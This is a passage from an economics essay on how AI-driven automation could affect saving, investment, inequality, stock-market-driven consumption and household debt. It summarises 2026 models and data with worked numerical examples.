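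The spending argument is therefore weakest in the scenario where people most often use it, because the same never-falling returns that would let owners take nearly all income would also keep them building. A shortage of buyers is more likely in a case like Albrecht's transition scenario, where capital takes most of the income but returns drop until owners stop adding machines. Even then, fast obsolescence would help keep investment up. If 100 of the 300 units of capital are chips that lose 30% of their value a year, and the rest loses 5%, replacement alone takes 40 units a year. That is more than the 36 units of investment needed at a capital share of 70%, provided companies still find the chips worth replacing.

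A reader of Imas's essay raised the simpler objection that someone has to make the island parable's automatic coconut harvester. As long as people do part of that work, an investment boom pays wages, and those workers buy consumer goods.

### Caballero's high-capital economy

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) models how saving, interest rates and AI investment could reinforce each other. The version of July 2026 begins with production:

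output = A × (ordinary capital)^α × (human labor + AI labor)^(1 − α)

A is the level of technology, and α is the share of output that ordinary capital earns. AI labor comes from AI capital, such as a data center running trained models.

When capital is scarce, companies use all of it as ordinary capital, and each addition earns less than the one before. Once they have enough, they start buying AI capital too. Ordinary capital and AI labor then grow together, so the return on capital stops falling. During this stage, a unit of AI capital earns exactly the wages of the labor it replaces. Returns start to fall again when AI reaches a limit set by data, power or how fast organizations can adopt it.

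The next part is saving. As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers spend all their wages and owners value wealth for its own sake. The richer owners are, the lower the return at which they are willing to hold their wealth. In the long run,

interest rate = ρ / (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

Here ρ measures impatience and θ measures how much owners care about being wealthy. If θ were zero, the interest rate would equal ρ no matter how rich they became.

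The capital stock can stay constant when a machine earns just enough to cover depreciation and this interest rate. As AI spreads, earnings per machine hold steady while the return that owners require keeps falling, so the two can match at three different sizes of the capital stock. The economy can settle at the smallest or the largest, while the middle one is a tipping point.

Caballero gives a numerical example to illustrate the model, without trying to match real data. Its parameters imply roughly these results, with output in the low-capital economy set to 100:

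| | Low-capital economy | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, compared with the low-capital economy | 100% | 133% |
| Output | 100 | 110.8 |
| Wages, which workers spend | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| Owners' consumption | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Investment | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The tipping point is at about 11% more capital than the low-capital economy has. Below that point, extra machines earn less than owners require, so investors who priced everything correctly would leave the economy in its low-capital state.

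It takes a period of excessive optimism to get past the tipping point. Suppose investors believe that AI capital earns a few percentage points a year more than it does. They bid up its price, and companies respond by building more. Owners cut their own consumption to pay for this, and the demand for funds pushes interest rates up. The extra return never arrives, so the belief fades:

belief after t years = initial belief / (1 + h × t)

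Investors learn faster when h is higher. If the capital stock passes the tipping point before the belief becomes too weak, share prices fall but the economy still reaches the high-capital state, where interest rates are lower than at the start. If investors learn too soon, prices crash and the capital stock shrinks back.

Caballero simulates both outcomes, starting each time from a belief in an extra 5 percentage points a year. The belief lasts long enough if it takes 20 years to halve, but not if it halves in one year. A belief in only 0.3 extra points could in principle start the process, but it would have to last much longer because it would raise investment so little.

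Wages never fall below their starting level in either case, because they depend on the amount of ordinary capital per unit of labor, human or artificial, and that ratio never drops below where it began. The owners bear the losses, since they give up consumption and buy at prices that later fall, much as investors in Britain's railways did in the 1840s.

The model explains well how saving by the rich could support a larger capital stock, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that investment could replace most consumers. In the example's high-capital economy, households still buy 75% of output and workers alone buy 62%, partly because the example limits AI labor to about 7% of the human workforce. Caballero also assumes that companies invest whatever people don't consume, so nobody loses a job because goods go unsold.

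### How the result changed after January

In the January 2026 version, Caballero had argued that the optimism could be entirely rational. If investors all expected the high-capital economy, their high valuations would fund the investment that brought it about, which would justify those valuations. But a loss of confidence along the way could cause what Caballero called a self-fulfilling crash, in which prices fell without any bad news about the technology, investment collapsed, and the economy returned to the low-capital state that the pessimists had expected.

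In the July version, correct prices can keep an economy in the high-capital state but can no longer move it there from the low-capital one. The boom therefore depends on mistaken prices, and a crash comes when evidence corrects them too early. The interest rate also rises first and falls later, whereas in the January version the return that owners required fell during the boom.

The January version used an approximate rule for how owners' spending responds to their wealth, and the July version replaced that rule. Whether such a boom can be rational may therefore depend on fine details of how owners save. In both versions, the economy has two possible outcomes and may fail to reach the better one.

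### When automation can pay for itself

Workers' savings pay for part of today's investment, and automation could reduce those savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without them. They treat AI as *artificial labor*, which does tasks as a worker would but which somebody can own, copy and add to. They use *breakaway* for the point at which

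owners' savings from capital and artificial labor ≥ cost of maintaining the machines and automating more tasks

Suppose an economy produces 100 units. Ordinary capital earns 40, artificial labor earns 10 and people earn 50. Owners save half of their 50 units, or 25, and workers save a tenth of theirs, or 5. If keeping automation going takes 28 units a year, owners need 3 units of workers' savings.

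Suppose machines take over more tasks, and output falls to 98 because they do some of those tasks worse than people did. Capital earns 39.2, artificial labor earns 20 and people earn 38.8. Owners save 29.6 units, which covers the 28. Their savings can now fund automation even though the economy is smaller, because income has moved to people who save more of it. Edhan and Hellman consider this one of their main results. However, they take the pace of automation as given, so they don't explain why companies would hand over tasks that people still do better.

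Breakaway can also be temporary. For it to last, each further step must add at least as much to owners' savings as it adds to the cost of the next step. That could get harder because, in the basic version, the cost of automating at a given pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. It is five times as high when 90% of tasks are automated as when half are. The cost may rise less steeply if the required pace slows as fewer tasks remain.

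Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer. More artificial labor always adds to owners' savings, but it can raise or lower total wages. If ordinary capital earns 40% of income, adding artificial labor raises total wages when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labor is below 2.5 and lowers them when it's above 2.5. Total wages can shrink towards zero even while the remaining jobs pay well. If a job disappears only when machines can do all ten of its core tasks, automating 90% of tasks leaves about 65% of jobs, and automating 99% leaves about 10%.

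The model addresses whether there is enough money to pay for automation, but not whether people will buy what it produces. In the example, owners and workers together save 33.5 units after the change, 5.5 more than automation requires. Unless someone borrows the extra 5.5 units and spends them on something else, companies will sell less than they make. An economy well past breakaway would be closer to Imas's shortage of customers than one that still needed workers' savings.

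### Too little saving

*Robots Are Us* describes the opposite problem, in which falling wages leave the young with too little to save. According to Imas, national income rises and then falls below its starting point in a simulation where the saving rate is 20% and the share of old code that remains useful in the next period rises from zero to 70%. Wages end up 25% lower and long-run welfare 16.5% lower. At a saving rate of 85%, the loss disappears.

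The decline would be slow, because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have time to respond. If people lived forever, they would correct the capital shortage themselves, since scarce capital earns high returns, which encourage saving. In *Robots Are Us*, though, the young can save only from their wages, so high returns don't help much when wages are low.

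*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) reaches a similar result with a simpler model. Better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when saving is low and when consumers readily switch from goods only people can make to goods robots can make. In some versions of the model, a small improvement in robots hurts later generations while a large one helps them. Payments between generations could let everyone gain.

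*Robots Are Us* differs from Caballero's model mainly in who the owners are. Its owners are retired people who spend everything they have, so moving income to them reduces saving, whereas Caballero's owners save more as they get richer. The evidence on how the rich save fits Caballero's assumption better, so a shortage of saving is unlikely if AI's profits go mainly to billionaires. A shortage would be more plausible if most of the shares belonged to retired people living off their pensions.

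### Energy, land and people who can build

Physical limits could end a machine-building boom even if owners had plenty of money and were willing to keep investing it. Energy use has a lot of room to grow at first, since people use about 20 terawatts and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew 10% a year along with the machines, it would reach 2% of that sunlight after 50 years and all of it after about 91. More efficient machines would delay this, but growth that fast could not continue on Earth for centuries.

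The more immediate problem is speed, because companies can order chips faster than anyone can build power plants, transmission lines and mines. When the supply of something can't grow, more spending on it just raises its price, as when billionaires bid for a beautiful beach. Savings spent on scarce sites and existing buildings don't pay for anything new to be produced, so they don't make up for the fall in consumer spending.

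Shortages like these were already visible in 2026. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes widespread reports of businesses that couldn't find construction workers, partly because of deportations. Prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Part of companies' AI spending therefore went to higher prices for the same equipment.

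### AI investment in 2026

American data allow a partial test of whether AI can raise investment enough to matter. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the asset manager Apollo, estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% growth in GDP over three quarters.

But the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The investment figure leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which creates more work at home. Worldwide, the imports don't offset the investment, because the equipment counts as output in the countries that make it. But the good part of the new spending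 that goes abroad does less to help American workers who lose wages.

AI investment has also replaced other investment. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, and technology investment as a whole grew by 50%. But total productive investment by private companies stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many other kinds of investment fell.

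This continued in 2026. Wiseman reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters, and blames high mortgage rates. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centers displacing home building. Baker adds that construction of business structures other than data centers has been shrinking since the start of 2025. But total business investment grew at its fastest pace since 2020, so McKinsey's result may not hold for 2026 as a whole.

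Rising interest rates also suggest that the economy is short of resources rather than customers. The rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen about one percentage point in a year. Baker says most people attribute the bulk of this to AI spending, but he suspects that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher. If AI is the cause, the rise fits the early part of Caballero's transition. Caballero cites a study by Andrews and Farboodi that found long-term yields fall around the release of major AI models, as they might if investors expected rates to fall eventually. Neither finding shows what would happen if wages collapsed, because American workers still earn about half of all income.

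EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports on a Brookings paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. In the paper's central case, the United States spends $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. This averages 3.63% of GDP a year, more than in two earlier American infrastructure booms. At Imas's spending rates, that investment could make up for a fall of about five percentage points in the labor share, if all of it came on top of other investment and went to American producers. Making up for the collapse in the labor share that Imas describes would take more than ten times as much investment.

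Mao lists signs that an economy is starting to do without consumers. They include high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, a fall in household consumption as a share of GDP, and profits that grow because companies sell more to each other and pay less to staff. In late 2026, the United States had record profits, but neither high unemployment nor low inflation.

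## How inequality affects economic stability

Economic stability here means the absence of deep slumps and financial crises. An economy can have enough buyers in most years and still be prone to crashes. Political stability is a separate matter, since a country can have riots during an economic boom. Inequality could make crashes more or less likely by affecting share prices, debt, and how governments respond to both.

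### When share prices fall

The AI boom has made American shareholders much richer, and people who feel richer tend to spend more. A stock market crash would reverse this. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examines how consumer spending would change if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 25%, 35% or 50%.

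Such falls are uncommon, but Mitra and Rapach count five of more than 25% since the middle of the 20th century. They also note that stock prices, relative to companies' average profits over the previous ten years, are approaching levels last seen at the peak of the dot-com boom. To estimate the effect on consumption, they combine data on household wealth, the part of it held in stocks, and how much households change their spending when their stock wealth changes by a dollar. They project falls in consumption that are large by historical standards and big enough to affect the business cycle.

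A rough calculation shows how much depends on the last of those three ingredients. The American stock market is worth about $80 trillion, going by figures in Baker (2026), *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*. A 25% fall would therefore destroy $20 trillion. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek estimate that people spend 3.2 cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. That makes $640 billion, or 2.8% of the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend each year. The table repeats the calculation for the other two falls, and for the lowest and highest spending rates that economists have recently proposed:

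| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Lost consumption at 1 cent per dollar | At 3.2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20 trillion | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 35% | $28 trillion | 1.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 50% | $40 trillion | 1.8% | 5.7% | 8.9% |

These percentages are somewhat too high, because foreigners own part of the American market. They measure the loss against what people would otherwise have spent. Consumption grew 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a loss of 2.8% would cancel about a year's growth. For comparison, consumption fell a little over 1% in 2009, the worst year of the last financial crisis.

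A fall in share prices would also reduce the incomes of people who own no shares. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared parts of the United States where residents own a lot of stock with parts where they own little. When share prices rose, employment and pay in the stock-rich places grew faster in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants. They did not grow faster in industries that sell to the rest of the country, which suggests that local shareholders' spending was the cause. The economists calculate that a 20% rise in share prices raises the country's total pay by at least 1.7% unless the central bank counteracts it. If falling prices have an equally strong effect, a 25% fall would cut total pay by about 2%.

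### Whether shareholders still spend 3 cents per dollar

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the rate of spending from stock wealth has dropped to about 1 cent per dollar since the pandemic. According to Baker, Furman reasons that stock wealth has grown enormously in the past five years, so if people spent 3 cents per dollar, consumption would now be an unusually large share of GDP, which it isn't.

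Baker, who has long warned of an AI bubble, suspects that the missing consumption is in housing. National accounts treat buying a home as investment and measure homeowners' housing consumption by what their homes would rent for. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20% more than rents. If homeowners think of that extra cost as spending, they have been consuming more than the accounts show. Raising the official figure for homeowners' housing consumption by 20% would add $530 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, to total consumption and bring the spending rate much closer to 3 cents. Baker calls this speculative, but if he is right, a stock market crash could also bring down house prices. Beach and colleagues estimate that people cut their spending by about 5 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lose, several times the estimated cut for each dollar lost in shares.

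*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a study from the French central bank, attributes about half of American consumption growth in 2025 to rising household wealth, a contribution close to the one just before the 2008 crisis. This seems to support the higher rate, but it is poor evidence against Furman because Bigot and Espic estimated their model on data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied it to 2025. If shareholders changed their habits after the pandemic, as Furman argues, the model would overstate wealth's contribution.

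The fall in share prices at the end of 2026 may help to settle this. The S&P 500 fell 12% between October 6 and November 20, and investors lost close to $10 trillion, according to Kotlikoff's *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* (2026). If prices stay down, consumption should end up about 0.4% lower at Furman's rate and 1.4% lower at the usual one. Spending had already stalled in October, but that was probably too early for share prices to be the main reason. The index was still only about 5% below its high in mid-November, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026).

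### Whether concentrated ownership softens the blow

The effect of a stock market crash on the economy depends on how much people cut their spending for each dollar they lose, and the rich cut back very little. News reports often warn that the economy now depends on rich shareholders because the top 20% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, but that figure makes the danger look greater than it is.

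Take a 30% fall in share prices, which would destroy $24 trillion. The top 20% of earners own about 90% of the stock, and Beach and colleagues' spending rates are 0.8 cents per dollar for that group and 7.5 cents for everyone else:

- The top 20% lose $21.6 trillion and cut their spending by about $173 billion.
- Everyone else loses $2.4 trillion and cuts spending by about $180 billion.

If the top 20% do 57% of all consumer spending, as Hoham and Yang of the Dallas Fed estimate, they would be cutting back by a little over 1%. The total loss is 1.6% of consumption. It would be 4.4% if the top 20% owned only half of the stock, and 0.9% if they owned all of it. (Beach and colleagues estimated these rates for wealth of all kinds, so the comparison between the cases is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

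Concentrated ownership therefore makes consumption steadier when share prices fall. Beach and colleagues also conclude that demand has become less responsive to asset prices. But Mitra and Rapach find that consumption responds more strongly to the stock market than it used to, and Ma reports a large rise in spending per dollar of stock wealth since 2010.

The disagreement is partly about the spending rate itself, but part of it may be only apparent, because owners now have many more dollars of stock to lose. Suppose shares are worth one year's consumption and owners spend 4 cents per dollar of wealth. A 10% fall in share prices then cuts consumption by 0.4%. If shares grow to three times a year's consumption while the spending rate halves to 2 cents, the same fall cuts consumption by 0.6%. The American stock market is now worth about three and a half times a year's consumption. Econbrowser's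 *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) reports that shares and mutual funds make up 31% of household net worth, compared with 26% in 2000.

If AI keeps moving income to capital, share prices could keep rising relative to wages, and the number of people who own shares could keep falling. Higher share prices would make a crash more damaging to consumption, while concentrated ownership would limit the damage, but the two effects would not necessarily cancel out.

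### How bad an AI crash could be

A crash would also reduce investment, since companies would have less reason to build data centers. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates both effects using the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. In the model, the extra spending on data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because Furman assumes that 75% of that spending went to imports. Adding the stock market gains brought the total to about 0.6%.

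If the data center boom ended and the AI-related gains in share prices disappeared, the effects in the model would roughly reverse. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. But Baker expects that a 30% fall in the whole stock market and the end of the AI investment boom would almost certainly cause one. If people cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lost, the drop in consumption alone would be slightly more than 2% of GDP.

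Baker and Furman disagree partly because they describe different crashes. Baker's takes 30% off every company's value, while Furman's removes only the gains from AI. In Furman's model, the Federal Reserve also lowers interest rates when the economy weakens, and there is good evidence that it does this. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) found that since the mid-1990s low stock returns have predicted easier monetary policy, mainly because officials worried about the effect on consumption. With inflation now above the Fed's target, officials might wait longer than usual before cutting rates.

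A model like this captures panic least well. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) agrees that lower share prices would not by themselves make GDP shrink, but warns that a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty, which reduces spending on its own. The economist Jeffrey Korzenik told Marketplace that manufacturers with no connection to AI might put off buying robots if they lost confidence in the economy. Furman describes the simulation as one model and not the definitive truth.

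Past crashes suggest that falling asset prices do much more damage to the economy when debt is high. The dot-com crash halved the value of American shares, but the recession of 2001 was mild. The crisis of 2008 was much worse, largely because households and banks had borrowed so much against houses.

### How the savings of the rich become other people's debts

When companies don't want to borrow everything the rich save, others can borrow the rest. In the 100-unit economy, workers earn 60 units, and owners earn 40 and save 20. If companies invest only 10, owners can lend the other 10 to workers, who then spend 70 instead of 60, and companies sell everything they make.

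That works for a while. After ten years the workers owe about 100 units, and at an interest rate of 4% they pay the owners 4 units a year. If the owners then stop lending, workers can spend only 56 units. The owners spend half of the interest they receive, which adds 2 units to their usual 20, so total consumption is 78. That is about 10 units less than in the last year of lending. It is also 2 units less than if nobody had borrowed, because the interest payments keep moving income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who spend half.

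In *Indebted Demand*, Mian, Straub and Sufi build a full model on this difference in saving. As inequality rises, the rich save more, interest rates fall, and other people borrow. Their debts then hold back demand, so the natural interest rate falls further. When a central bank cuts rates, it creates a boom partly by encouraging more borrowing, which weakens demand later. With enough debt, the economy can get stuck at the zero lower bound. In the example, lowering the interest rate from 4% to 2% would halve the workers' payments, which helps explain why a heavily indebted economy needs low rates.

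Equitable Growth's *Understanding the macroeconomic consequences of rising income and wealth inequality* argues that once households are unwilling or unable to take on more debt, governments borrow the savings of the rich instead. But a government that later taxes ordinary people to pay interest to the rich recreates the same problem. Taxing the rich, or reducing inequality in the first place, avoids it.

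*Why the Rich Get Richer and Interest Rates Go Down* objects to the model because total saving in the United States did not rise as a share of the economy, so there was no glut of savings to push interest rates down. But the rich can save more without raising total saving. If they want to save more and companies don't want to invest more, interest rates can fall until other households borrow the difference. One group's extra saving then matches another's extra debt, and the total stays the same. The flat total does show that something else, such as weaker demand for investment, could have lowered interest rates just as well.

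### The years before 1929 and 2008

The United States has had two very large financial crises in the past century, and inequality and household debt rose together before both. Kumhof, Rancière and Winant (2015), in *Inequality, Leverage, and Crises*, compare the periods 1920 to 1929 and 1983 to 2008. In the later period, the top 5% of earners increased their share of income from about 22% to 34%. The debt of the other 95% of households rose from about 62% of a year's income to about 147%, while the debt of the top 5% fell relative to their income.

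Their model has two groups. The top 5% value wealth for its own sake, as the owners do in Fornaro and Wolf's model, so when their share of income rises, they lend their savings to the other 95%, who borrow to keep up their consumption as their own share falls. The more people owe, the more tempting it becomes to default. A bad year can then set off a wave of defaults, which reduces output and makes everyone poorer. Kumhof (2015), in *Income inequality causes higher debt leverage among all but the richest households*, calculates that this process can account for around three-quarters of the rise in American debt between 1983 and 2008.

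A default cancels some of the debt, but it doesn't change the division of income that led to the borrowing. Unless workers' incomes recover, the debt can build up again.

This evidence is limited to two episodes in one country. Many other things changed before 2008, including mortgage lending rules and the amount of money flowing in from Asia. A model designed to match the years before 2008 will fit them well, so other countries provide a better test.

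In 2012, the economists Michael Bordo and Christopher Meissner tested whether rising inequality leads to credit booms and banking crises, using data from 14 rich countries between 1920 and 2000. Credit booms made banking crises more likely, as expected. But a rising income share for the rich did not lead to credit booms; only low interest rates and economic expansions reliably did.

Inequality might cause low interest rates, if Mian and colleagues are right that the saving of the rich pushes rates down. A study that treats inequality and low rates as competing explanations could then attribute to low rates an effect that began with inequality. Rich people in one country can also finance a housing boom in another, which a comparison of each country's inequality with its own credit would miss.

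Newer studies give the theory more support. Cristiano Perugini and colleagues found that, across 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007, private debt was higher where income was more concentrated. Pascal Paul of the San Francisco Fed used much longer historical records and found that rising inequality at the top predicted financial crises even better than credit growth did. In Paul's data, inequality was linked to crises through booms in asset prices.

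That result only partly fits the AI boom. Share prices and top incomes have risen together, but Paul also found that crises tend to follow slow productivity growth. If AI makes the economy much more productive, borrowers and companies will find it easier to pay their debts. These studies all look at patterns across a limited number of crises. They show at most that inequality raises the risk of a crisis, though careless lending can cause one in a fairly equal country too.

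### Debts that workers took on before AI

Automation could cause a debt crisis even without new borrowing, because people take out mortgages on the assumption that they will keep earning about what they earn now. Suppose someone with a salary of $120,000 takes out a mortgage with payments of $36,000 a year, a reasonable 30% of their income. If AI takes over that job and their next one pays $70,000, the same payments take 51%.

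The investment research firm Citrini Research described a scenario set in June 2028, summarized in Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026). AI has made so many workers redundant that unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak, and the $13 trillion home mortgage market is under threat. Layoffs reduce spending, and companies respond to lower sales by replacing more workers with AI.

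Real share prices did reach a high in October 2026, but unemployment was only 4% in November, so the central part of the scenario hasn't happened. The scenario also doesn't include an estimate of how likely such a spiral is. But it does identify a risk that the longer-run models leave out. Those models compare an economy before automation with one after it, whereas old debts are most dangerous in between, when workers still owe money that they borrowed against higher wages. The size of this risk depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If wages in an occupation decline over 20 years, many of its workers can pay off their mortgages first, but hardly any can if the decline takes two years.

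### How governments might respond

Governments can prevent or shorten a slump in many ways, including lower interest rates, unemployment benefits and relief for borrowers. Whether they use these measures depends partly on who has political influence.

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that concentrated wealth both causes and results from policies that favor the rich, such as low taxes on capital, weak antitrust enforcement and cuts to programs that help ordinary people. Krugman thinks AI would probably have done limited harm in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and regulators were stricter. He thinks severe harm is more likely now, unless AI itself provokes a reaction against the power of the very rich.

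The reaction to inequality has so far been mostly verbal. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, has called AI "a source of divergence within countries and across countries", according to The Express Tribune's *AI and widening wealth gap* (2026). Californian voters rejected a tax on billionaires in November. The great reduction in American wealth inequality came after the crash of 1929 and the Depression, which suggests that voters and politicians may correct extreme inequality only after it contributes to a disaster or a disaster discredits the people at the top.

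Some policies stabilize the economy by protecting the wealth of the rich. When the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates after a fall in share prices, it supports spending and jobs, but also the prices of shares, most of which belong to the wealthiest tenth of households. Ma's article argues that the closer link between the stock market and the economy gives both the Fed and Congress more incentive to help Wall Street. If investors come to count on that help, they may take bigger risks. Sending money directly to people who have lost their wages would support demand without protecting shareholders in this way, but it usually requires a vote in the legislature, which takes longer than a central bank decision.

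### What would remain under full automation

Lending to households against their wages would mostly disappear, because few people would have wages. The mechanism in Kumhof and colleagues' model would then stop once existing debts were gone. Lenders might instead accept government payments or dividends as security. A public wealth fund that bars people from selling their stakes could also bar them from borrowing against them.

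Government debt could take the place of household debt. The owners would lend their savings to the government, which would pay the money out to everyone else. How long this could last depends heavily on growth. If a government borrows 10% of GDP every year, interest included, its debt eventually settles at about 110% of GDP when the economy grows 10% a year, but at about 510% when it grows 2%. An automated economy that grew quickly could run such deficits for a long time. If growth stopped, it would struggle to sustain them, and the people who depended on the payments would suffer more than the owners.

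Share prices would have less effect on consumption, because the owners would spend little of their wealth. But share prices could still have a large effect on investment. Caballero's model includes booms and crashes in which high valuations finance new machines. In the 100-unit economy, investment rises from 20 units to 45 after automation, so a loss of confidence that cuts investment by a fifth initially removes 9 units of spending, compared with 4 before automation.

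But each unit of lost investment would reduce other spending by less. Before automation, people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar, so each cut in income leads to a large further cut in spending, and the loss of 4 units grows to 20. After automation, they spend only 55 cents, and the loss of 9 units also grows to 20. Output falls by a fifth in both cases. In this simple economy, automation doesn't make an investment slump deeper, but stability would depend less on consumers' habits and more on owners' expectations.

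Those expectations could become more erratic if there were very few owners. When a million investors each make their own plans, many of their mistakes cancel out. If ten families each made a tenth of all investment, one family's decision to stop investing would cut the total by 10%. But the families would also be rich enough to keep investing through a panic if they agreed to do so. Everyone else would have little influence over which happened, except through the government.
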